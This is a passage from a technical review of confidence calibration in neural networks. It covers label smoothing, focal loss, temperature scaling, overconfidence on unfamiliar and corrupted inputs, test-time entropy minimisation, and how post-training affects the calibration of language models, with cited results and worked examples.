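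If penalising confidence does harm, rewarding it might help. Negative amounts of label smoothing or L1 penalty ruined accuracy or made training fail, so Wang and colleagues reversed focal loss instead:

inverse focal loss = −(1 + p_true)^γ log p_true

Under inverse focal loss with γ = 1, an example whose true class has a probability of 0.9 gets a gradient 1.8 times as large as under log loss, and one at 0.1 gets a gradient 0.87 times as large. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the network already fits well, and the raw outputs become even more overconfident. After temperature scaling, inverse focal loss gave a lower ECE than log loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Log loss did better on SVHN, and ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 was best on 20 Newsgroups. With histogram binning, inverse focal loss beat log loss on CIFAR-100 but not on SVHN or CIFAR-10. These results are too mixed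 to recommend inverse focal loss as a default, but they do show that a network with more overconfident raw outputs can be better calibrated after recalibration.

Weight decay seems to involve the same tradeoff. Guo and colleagues found that it improves calibration, but Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, report that it makes networks harder to recalibrate and leaves them worse calibrated afterward.

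### Errors that are harder to detect

AUROC, the chance that a right prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one, tests for lost information more directly. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, measured it for several training methods known to improve calibration:

| Network and dataset | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss | L1 penalty | Mixup |
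| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.819 | 0.907 | 0.872 | 0.869 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.932 | 0.853 | 0.919 | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.850 | 0.829 | 0.842 | 0.827 | 0.840 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.869 | 0.862 | 0.875 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.859 | 0.851 | 0.848 | – | 0.857 |

Plain log loss had the highest AUROC in every row, and also in tests of two more networks on both CIFAR datasets. The other methods lowered AUROC by widely varying amounts. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the ResNet-110's AUROC by nine points, while focal loss barely lowered it and still cut ECE from 4.1% to 1.6%. Mixup had a better AURC than log loss on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks, partly because the networks trained with it made fewer mistakes.

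Zhu and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered confidence on correct predictions and made it overlap more with confidence on wrong ones. They also count low confidence on correct predictions as a calibration fault in itself. That goes too far, since any calibrated model that makes mistakes has confidence below 1 on many of its correct predictions. The overlap is the real problem, and temperature scaling didn't remove it. A temperature fitted on validation data made AUROC slightly worse, and one chosen on the test set barely improved it.

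Better calibration doesn't have to lower AUROC, however. Zhu and colleagues combined sharpness-aware minimisation with averaging the network's weights over the later part of training, both of which favour low curvature. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 4.1% to 0.5% while AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.938. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 15.7% to 3.4% and AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.872. In ordinary training, they had seen AUROC fall in the later stages while accuracy kept improving, and the combination prevented most of that fall.

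### Why label smoothing damages the ranking

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a segmentation network on street scenes, varying only the amount of label smoothing for each. Smoothing often lowered the error rate slightly when every prediction was accepted. When users rejected the less confident predictions, the smoothed networks did worse than the unsmoothed ones, and more smoothing made the results worse. A user who demanded at most 1% errors on ImageNet could accept almost none of a smoothed network's predictions.

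This result seems odd because smoothing preserves the order of the targets. If the true probability of a class is q, smoothing by a share α over K classes changes the target to (1 − α)q + α/K, which still rises with q. A network that matched its targets perfectly would therefore still rank its predictions correctly. The damage must come from networks fitting some inputs better than others, and Xia and colleagues trace it through the gradients.

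The gradient of log loss with respect to a logit is p_k − q_k, the network's probability for the class minus the true one. Label smoothing replaces q_k with the softened target. Subtracting one gradient from the other leaves the extra push due to smoothing:

α(q_k − 1/K)

A positive value pushes the logit down. The 1/K part is the same for every class, so it has no effect on the softmax. The rest pushes each logit down in proportion to the class's true probability, so smoothing reduces confidence mainly in predictions that are likely to be right. With α = 0.1, the largest logit gets a push of about 0.09 if the prediction has a 90% chance of being right, but only 0.03 if it has a 30% chance. The difference is larger on a single labelled example, where a right prediction gets the full push on its largest logit and a wrong one gets essentially none.

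The trained networks fit this account. Among test predictions with the same confidence, wrong ones had larger top logits than right ones in the smoothed networks, whereas under log loss the two were about equal. Xia and colleagues then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, which the networks fit less well, and kept the most confident 10% of the ResNet-50's predictions:

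| Smoothing | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate of accepted predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

The gradient argument applies only when the network gets some training examples wrong or fits them poorly. Many ImageNet examples meet this condition, but networks on CIFAR usually end training with few or no errors, and smoothing damages the ranking there too. The narrow range of logits that Wang and colleagues observed may better explain the damage on CIFAR.

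The result also helps explain why EfficientNet-V2-XL never reached 95% accuracy at any coverage in tests by Galil and colleagues. The published training code for its model family uses label smoothing.

Zhou, Li and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis in *MaxSup* (2025) by analysing the loss. Label smoothing adds a term equal to α times the gap between the labelled class's logit and the average logit. When the prediction is wrong, this term lowers the labelled class's logit relative to the wrong one above it. MaxSup replaces the labelled class's logit in this term with the largest logit, so it pushes down the network's top choice, right or wrong. For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, accuracy was 74.2% with log loss, 75.9% with label smoothing and 76.1% with MaxSup. These accuracy figures don't show whether MaxSup restores the ranking.

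For networks that already exist, Xia and colleagues recommend logit normalisation, a method from *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean logit from every logit.
2. Raise the absolute values to a power P, add them up and take the P-th root.
3. Divide the largest logit by the result, and use this number as the confidence score.

P is usually a whole number from 1 to 8, chosen using validation data. Suppose the two largest logits are 10 and 8 for one input and 6 and 4 for another, and the rest are negligible. Softmax gives both inputs a confidence of 0.88. With P = 5, their scores are 0.94 and 0.98, so the input with the larger top logit now ranks lower. In a smoothed network, that input is more likely to be misclassified. Normalisation made the smoothed networks rank inputs nearly as well as networks trained with log loss. It did little for the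 log-loss networks, whose top logits don't carry this extra information. The score isn't a probability, so anyone who needs one still has to calibrate separately.

### Evidence in favour of penalties

The strongest results against plain log loss with a temperature come from losses that target calibration more directly. ECE can't serve as a training loss, because a small change in a confidence usually leaves it in the same bin, so bin membership has no gradient. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) makes the error differentiable by letting each prediction belong partly to every bin, but mostly to the nearest ones. The paper also proposes a second loss, which rewards low entropy on right predictions and high entropy on wrong ones.

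On CIFAR-100, log loss gave an ECE of 9.1%, which a temperature reduced to 5.4%. Focal loss gave 4.7%, and focal loss with the entropy-based term gave 1.6%, but a temperature raised these to 6.5% and 4.2%. The temperature was chosen to minimise log loss, and that value need not minimise ECE. These ECE figures average squared differences, so they aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

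The advantage was smaller on other datasets. On ImageNet, log loss with a temperature had an ECE of 2.2%, compared with 1.9% for the best combination of a calibration loss and a temperature. On CIFAR-10, focal loss without a calibration loss did worse than log loss when both had a temperature, at 2.7% against 2.0%. Karandikar and colleagues reported the settings with the lowest ECE among those within 1% of the best accuracy, which favours losses with more settings to tune. Their results also depend on ECE, as the original results for log loss did.

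Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, report log loss, which makes their comparison more informative. They trained ResNet-101 networks from scratch and tested them on ordinary images and on rotated or distorted ones:

| Dataset | Plain | Label smoothing | Temperature | Plain, altered images | Label smoothing, altered images | Temperature, altered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
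| SVHN | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 5.29 | 2.19 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 2.03 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.98 | 1.58 | 1.78 | 5.70 | 2.54 | 3.32 |

On ordinary images, the temperature did better on two datasets and label smoothing did better on CIFAR-100, where the networks were only about 65% accurate. On altered images, smoothing did better on all three. A temperature fitted on familiar images corrects only the overconfidence on those images, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that the correction doesn't by itself make a network robust to new conditions. Karandikar and colleagues also found that, on distorted CIFAR images, focal loss had a lower ECE than log loss with a temperature. A method can have lower log loss on altered images and still rank predictions worse, as in the sketch experiment, so the choice there depends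 on whether the user needs probabilities or a way to filter predictions.

Scarce data is another reason to consider a penalty, because examples held out to fit a temperature can't be used for training. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) found that a temperature calibrated about as well as a special training loss, and recommended the training loss mainly when there are too few scans to hold any out. But tuning a penalty's strength also requires held-out data. An engineer can use cross-validation to choose the strength, or to fit a temperature to predictions on held-out folds, and in either case then train the final network on all the data.

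Kalampalikis and colleagues also avoid a calibration set. They train the network's last layer at a lower learning rate than the rest, using ordinary log loss and only the training data. On ordinary images, their log losses on the three datasets were 0.16, 0.38 and 1.08, equal to or better than those of both other methods in the table. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, their log loss was 1.57, worse than both.

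With noisy labels, a penalty can improve the predictions themselves, which a temperature can't. Xia and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lukasik and colleagues in which label smoothing made networks trained on noisy labels more accurate. Smoothing also cut ECE in Han and colleagues' tests with random labels, but they didn't compare it with a temperature. Some researchers have proposed negative smoothing for noisy labels, but Xia and colleagues couldn't train stably with it. They point out that its loss has no minimum, since it keeps falling as the probabilities of the unlabelled classes approach zero.

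### Choosing between a penalty and a temperature

Log loss with a temperature is the sensible starting point. A penalty should have to beat it in a direct comparison:

1. Set aside validation and test data. Train one network with plain log loss and others with two or three strengths of the penalty, repeating each with several random starts.
2. Fit a temperature for every network, including the penalised ones, on half of the validation data.
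3. On the other half, measure accuracy, AUROC, and log loss and ECE after the temperature. Record the uncorrected ECE too, but don't choose by it.
4. Choose the network with the lowest corrected log loss if its probabilities will feed into decisions. If users will only reject doubtful predictions, choose by the error rate at the coverage they intend to use.
5. Measure the chosen network once on the test data. If the inputs are likely to change, repeat the comparison on examples from another place or period.

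Uncorrected ECE is a poor guide to the strength because it mostly favours the value that brings mean confidence down to accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained on 3,000 to 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the best strength by this measure kept falling as the training set grew and accuracy improved. A strength tuned on a small dataset therefore needs tuning again after the dataset grows. A reasonable starting range for the smoothing share is 0.01 to 0.1, with increases only while the corrected log loss improves.

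Several signs suggest that a penalty is too strong:

- The fitted temperature is well below 1, as it was for focal loss on CIFAR-10 (0.76). A temperature can repair this underconfidence, but the penalty has overshot.
- AUROC is lower, or corrected log loss higher, than for the plain network, even though uncorrected ECE is better.
- Accuracy falls by more than the variation between random starts.
- Training examples that the network learned early and late end up with nearly the same largest logit.
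- Among predictions with similar confidence, the wrong ones have larger top logits, or logit normalisation clearly improves the ranking.

If the network is too expensive to retrain, its users can rank predictions by the normalised score. To get probabilities, they can fit a curve on held-out data that maps the score to accuracy.

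## Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The corrections described so far all rely on held-out examples that resemble the inputs a network receives in use. But lenses get dirty, hospitals buy new scanners, and people upload pictures of things that belong to none of the classes. A peaked output is least reliable on inputs like these, because neither training nor calibration has tied confidence to accuracy for them.

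### No way to answer "none of these"

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. If the classifier of cats, dogs and foxes is given a photograph of a teapot, it must still give one of those classes a probability of at least one third, although it has no chance of being right. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so the output doesn't show whether all three classes scored low.

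In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. Its mean confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on random noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel could use it to flag such images, but the overlap was so large that a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

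### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also prove that confidence can rise as an input moves away from the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay on and off, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The pattern of active units therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α:

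1. The points αx lie on a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves a region never returns to it. With finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one.
2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed.
3. The gap between the logits of classes k and l is α(v_k − v_l) · x + a_k − a_l. It grows without limit unless the two classes have exactly the same slope in the direction of x.
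4. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of all the others, and its probability approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights v in any region. Ties in step 3 then occur for almost no x.

A tiny network that tells cats from dogs by their weight x in kilograms shows the effect:

cat logit = 2

dog logit = 0.5 max(0, x − 4) − 0.3 max(0, x − 12)

Above 12 kg, the dog logit is 0.2x + 1.6, so it exceeds the cat logit by 0.2x − 0.4.

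| Weight | Dog logit | Cat logit | Prediction | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 kg | 0 | 2 | cat | 0.88 |
| 10 kg | 3 | 2 | dog | 0.73 |
| 20 kg | 5.6 | 2 | dog | 0.97 |
| 40 kg | 9.6 | 2 | dog | 0.9995 |
| 500 kg | 101.6 | 2 | dog | within 10⁻⁴³ of 1 |

The network could be well calibrated on cats and dogs and still classify a horse as a dog with confidence near 1. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.4 would leave that confidence within 10⁻¹⁸ of 1, so a rule that rejects low-confidence predictions would not reject this one.

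The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 1.5 for the network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. After they clipped the pixels back into the valid range, each of four networks still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, whose attention layers aren't piecewise linear.

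A radial basis function network behaves differently because each hidden unit responds only near one training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the output is nearly uniform. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ordinary network and adds an extra class, with a logit designed to exceed the others far from the data. In the weight example, x²/200 would work as the extra logit. It is 2 at 20 kg, well below the dog logit of 5.6, but 1,250 at 500 kg. An ordinary extra output wouldn't be enough, because the theorem applies to it too and a different class could still have the highest logit.

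Hein and colleagues changed the training instead. They added noise images, altered each one slightly to maximise the network's confidence, and penalised the resulting confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26 with no loss of accuracy. Its mean confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like its training data.

### Calibration under corruption

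A milder problem arises when the right answer is among the classes but the image is blurred, noisy or dark. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of methods under such shifts. They applied 16 kinds of corruption at five severities to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as severity increased, whatever the method. These are the median and upper quartile of ECE over all the corrupted sets:

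| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature fitted on clean images | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout during prediction | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but much less at high severities. On an ad-click prediction task, it made calibration worse. With randomly scrambled features, the median ECE was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without it.

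An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starts. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrains them, and disagree more on unfamiliar ones. If two networks give 0.99 to different classes, their average gives each class about 0.5. Five networks provided most of the benefit. Doubling the size of a single network didn't help, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from their greater capacity. But ensembles weren't best on the advertising task, where their median ECE was 0.100, no better than a plain network's.

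Mean confidence predicts accuracy poorly under shift. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a ResNet-50 on 23 altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. Mean confidence differed from true accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Subtracting the network's overconfidence on ordinary photographs reduced the error only to 22 points. One dataset, NINCO, contains only photographs that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, so every prediction on it is wrong, yet mean confidence was 50%.

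### Newer image models

Later networks stay better calibrated on corrupted images. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration worsened more slowly in vision transformers and MLP-Mixers than in other families, with or without temperature scaling. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on shifted ones. The families that were best calibrated on clean images also tended to be best calibrated under shift.

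Hekler and colleagues report that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, the three models that were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, became less accurate as corruption became more severe, but their ECE improved. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, their ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original, while that of three older models was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. Accuracy fell faster than confidence, as it usually does, and this cancelled some of the newer models' initial underconfidence. Their lower ECE doesn't mean they had become better at recognising unfamiliar images.

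Recalibration can remove that safety margin, because a temperature below 1 also makes the outputs more peaked on corrupted inputs. For EVA, a temperature fitted on clean images raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption severities and by 0.034 at the fifth. More flexible recalibration methods also raised ECE at these severities.

### Making outputs more peaked to raise accuracy

Some engineers deliberately make outputs more peaked on shifted data. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, noticed that predictions with lower entropy were more often right on corrupted images, and that entropy rose with the severity of corruption. Their method, also called Tent, lets a network adapt while in use, with no labels and no access to the training data. For each batch of 64 or 128 images, it works as follows:

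1. Recompute the mean and spread that each normalisation layer uses, from the current batch instead of the training data.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the average entropy of those predictions, and how it would change with the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies to its signals.
4. Adjust the scales and shifts to lower the entropy, and use the new values for the next batch.

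The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. When Wang and colleagues let the method change all the weights instead, it never did better than the unadapted network. Adapting to a single prediction would be pointless, because the network could put all the probability on its top class. The images in a batch share the same parameters, so a change has to lower entropy across many of them.

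On ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for step 1 alone. It didn't help on ImageNet-V2. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Why it works and why it collapses

With two classes, let m be the dog logit minus the cat logit and p the probability of "dog". The derivative of entropy with respect to m is −m p(1 − p). Lowering entropy therefore moves m further from zero, so each image pushes the shared parameters towards the class the network already predicts for it. This push is strongest when the predicted class has a probability of about 0.82 and weak when that probability is near 0.5 or 1.

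Suppose a corrupted batch contains three dogs with gaps of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.2, and three cats with gaps of −4.0, −4.5 and −5.0. The network misclassifies the third dog. The method adjusts a single number that it adds to all six gaps. The first two dogs pull this number up with a total force of 0.42, and the other four images pull it down with a total force of 0.20, so it rises. Once it passes 0.2, the network classifies the third dog correctly, and that image pulls the number up too. The number settles at about 1.8, where the network classifies all six images correctly.

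But entropy would be even lower if the number kept growing until the network called every image a dog with complete certainty. A more severe corruption can cause this kind of collapse directly. If all six gaps started 2 lower, they would all be negative, and every image would pull towards "cat". *COME* (2024) observed such a collapse with Tent, which eventually gave extremely high probability to one class.

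The idea that confident, correct predictions pull others across the boundary explains only part of the improvement in accuracy. Press and colleagues adapted a network to noisy ImageNet photographs after removing every image that it initially classified correctly. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. When they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten predictions, accuracy still rose by 7.9 points.

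One proposed explanation concerns the features that the network computes before its last layer. Minimising entropy gathers the images into tighter clusters in this feature space. At first these clusters stay close to the average features of the training classes, and accuracy improves. After many more steps the clusters remain tight but drift away from those averages, so the last layer assigns them to the wrong classes. In this second phase, the change in distance from the training averages had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in accuracy. Both phases have tight clusters and low entropy, so neither property can be used to detect when accuracy starts to fall.

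The same work led to a better way to estimate accuracy without labels. Press and colleagues adapt a network to the unlabelled dataset and count how many of its predictions on the first 1,000 images change, giving more weight to predictions that began with high confidence. They then convert this weighted count into an estimated accuracy, using a curve fitted on labelled datasets. The estimates were off by 5.8 points on average, compared with 26 points when mean confidence was used as the estimate.

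*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists several safeguards against collapse. One, from the method SHOT, lowers the entropy of each output while raising the entropy of the batch's average output, which penalises assigning every input to the same class. This could cause errors when all the inputs in a batch really do belong to one class. Researchers have also applied entropy minimisation to language models, as in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025).

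### What adaptation does to calibration

Entropy minimisation can also raise confidence without changing any predictions, since enlarging all the gaps lowers entropy too. Han, Yang and Kim (2025), in *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation*, measured accuracy and ECE at the highest severity of corruption, in percent:

| Adaptation | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, ECE | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, ECE |
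| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.7 | 10.2 | 53.3 | 17.7 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 85.5 | 4.9 | 60.7 | 8.3 |
| Tent | 87.8 | 5.5 | 64.3 | 8.9 |

Tent is better calibrated than the unadapted network, but all of that improvement comes from the new normalisation statistics. The entropy-minimisation step raised accuracy further but made calibration slightly worse. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) finds a similar tradeoff on ImageNet-C, where ECE tended to rise as adapted networks became more accurate than the original.

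In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the calibration error of a network adapted by Tent on noisy CIFAR-10 images rose steadily over time, to three times its initial level. A temperature fitted beforehand becomes outdated as the network keeps changing. With such a temperature, a ResNet-50 adapted by Tent was 77.1% accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but had an ECE of 22.7%. This is close to its error rate of 22.9%, which suggests that the network was almost certain of every prediction.

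Their alternative ignores the softmax output. It makes 20 variants of each image by randomly changing the mean and spread of its early features, which mostly affect style. The confidence is the share of variants that get the same prediction. A second factor lowers this confidence if the prediction also stays the same when the image's content changes. With this method, ECE for the same network was 6.4%.

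Han and colleagues replace the entropy loss with one that uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, and compares test images with a small stored sample of training images. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, their method had an ECE of 4.4% at 37.1% accuracy, compared with 7.8% at 37.4% for Tent.

### Testing a network before the inputs change

An engineer can measure most of these effects before a network goes into use:

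1. Build a shifted test set. Include labelled examples from another place, device or season, and corrupt some familiar test images at several severities, which leaves their labels valid. Add inputs that belong to none of the classes and count every prediction on them as an error.
2. For each severity, plot the accuracy of the predictions above each confidence threshold, as Ovadia and colleagues do, together with the number of predictions above it.
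3. Choose the lowest threshold that gives the required accuracy at the worst severity the network has to handle. Below that threshold, it should decline to answer.
4. Find the severity at which no useful threshold meets the requirement, and decide how to recognise those conditions in use.

Suppose a user needs 95% accuracy and gets these invented results on 1,000 images per condition:

| Condition | Predictions above 0.90 | Their accuracy | Predictions above 0.98 | Their accuracy |
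| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 700 | 97% | 500 | 99% |
| Moderate fog | 550 | 91% | 350 | 96% |
| Heavy fog | 400 | 70% | 250 | 80% |

A confidence threshold of 0.90, chosen on clear images, fails in moderate fog. A threshold of 0.98 works on clear images and in moderate fog but fails in heavy fog, where the system should decline every image. The user can watch for heavy fog without labels because the share of predictions with confidence above 0.98 drops from 35% to 25%.

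That signal won't catch an input like the horse, which gets higher confidence than any dog. The rule also needs a check on the input itself, such as declining any animal heavier than those in the training data. Even a high confidence threshold can fail when inputs come from unknown classes. In one of Ovadia and colleagues' tests, which mixed DNA sequences from 10 known and 60 unknown classes of bacteria, the best method was less than 65% accurate on predictions with confidence above 0.9.

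If the network adapts during use, a confidence threshold chosen at the start may soon be too low, so the engineer should test the adapting network for as long as it is planned to run. Resetting the network to its original weights at regular intervals limits how far it can drift. The adaptation method used by Press and colleagues does this every 1,000 steps.

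## Peaked output distributions in language models

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but its users want to know whether an answer is right. Researchers who call a language model's output peaked may mean its distribution over the next token, over the options in a multiple-choice question, or over the final answers it gives when asked the same question many times. One of these distributions can be peaked while another is spread out. Post-training often makes them more peaked than the model's accuracy justifies.

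### Tokens, options and final answers

Suppose a language model asked for the capital of Australia always begins "The capital of Australia is", then continues with "Canberra" 55% of the time and "Sydney" 45% of the time. The first five tokens have an entropy near zero and the sixth has 0.69, an average of 0.11 per token. The output is very peaked by that average, but almost half of the answers are wrong.

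The opposite can happen when a model is asked for the capital of France. If it writes "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It's Paris" with 0.35 and "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.25, the entropy over the three wordings is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. The entropy over answers is zero, because all three wordings give the same answer.

The probability of a whole response is also a poor guide, because it shrinks with length. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.99, the whole response has a probability of only 0.13. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 flips is all heads, but its probability is 0.08%, while sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads together account for 53%.

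Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this because the answer is a single token, the letter of the chosen option. But probability can still split between variants of the same answer, as Katz (2026) explains in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*. If "A" has a probability of 0.30, "A" with a space before it has 0.25 and "B" has 0.40, a program that compares single tokens will pick B, even though the two forms of A total 0.55.

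Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers to open-ended questions. They sample 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and group them by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching isn't enough. The confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model is calibrated if that share matches how often the most common answer is right. With 50 responses, an estimate of a true share of 0.7 is typically off by about 0.06 in either direction by chance.

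A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. That number is itself generated text and need not match any of the probabilities above.

### Before and after post-training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text by minimising log loss. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations, people's preferences between responses, or reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a reward. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known with two plots for multiple-choice questions, which showed that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training but not afterwards.

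Early results suggested that larger models might solve the problem of overconfidence. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

A broader comparison did not bear this out. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 post-trained models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, each with two phrasings of the instructions. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which could easily be chance). Their probabilities did help to separate right answers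 from wrong ones, and here the more accurate models did better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. These are seven of the 14:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

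SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate but had very different AUROCs, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a model's probabilities are. The scoring makes the probabilities look slightly better than they are, because it counted a response with no recognisable answer as wrong with a confidence of zero. Such responses were rare except in the weakest models.

Plaut and colleagues then let the models decline to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost 1 point under one scoring scheme and 2 under the other. A calibrated model should answer when the probability it assigns to its answer is above 1/2 under the first scheme and above 2/3 under the second. An overconfident model needs a higher threshold, and 20 labelled questions were enough to find one that improved scores substantially.

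Pre-training scores only tokens, but it may still produce calibration over meanings because correcting miscalibration lowers the loss. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right for 60% of the questions. Scaling down the probabilities of all wordings of that answer so that they sum to 0.6 would lower the log loss by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated for its top answer exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. They assume that pre-training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

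An adjustment like this has to start with the first token, before the answer appears. It is easy only if the question alone is enough to predict the distribution of the model's answers. This is true of a question like "What is the capital of France?" but often not when the model reasons step by step, because the final answer depends on the intermediate steps. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for pre-trained models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for post-trained models or for step-by-step reasoning.

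More than 650 experiments gave largely consistent results across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Pre-trained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model was fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning on example conversations, which uses log loss. Further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, made its calibration much worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

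### How a right-or-wrong reward concentrates probability

Reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a common algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable.

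Log loss and this reward are optimized by different probabilities when the question doesn't determine the answer. Suppose 60% of patients with certain symptoms have appendicitis and 40% have a kidney stone. A model that answers "appendicitis" with probability p and "kidney stone" otherwise has its lowest log loss at p = 0.6. Its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1, when the model always answers "appendicitis".

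Probability also tends to concentrate when several responses are right. If each response k had its own logit, the expected reward J would change with that logit at the rate

p_k (r_k − J)

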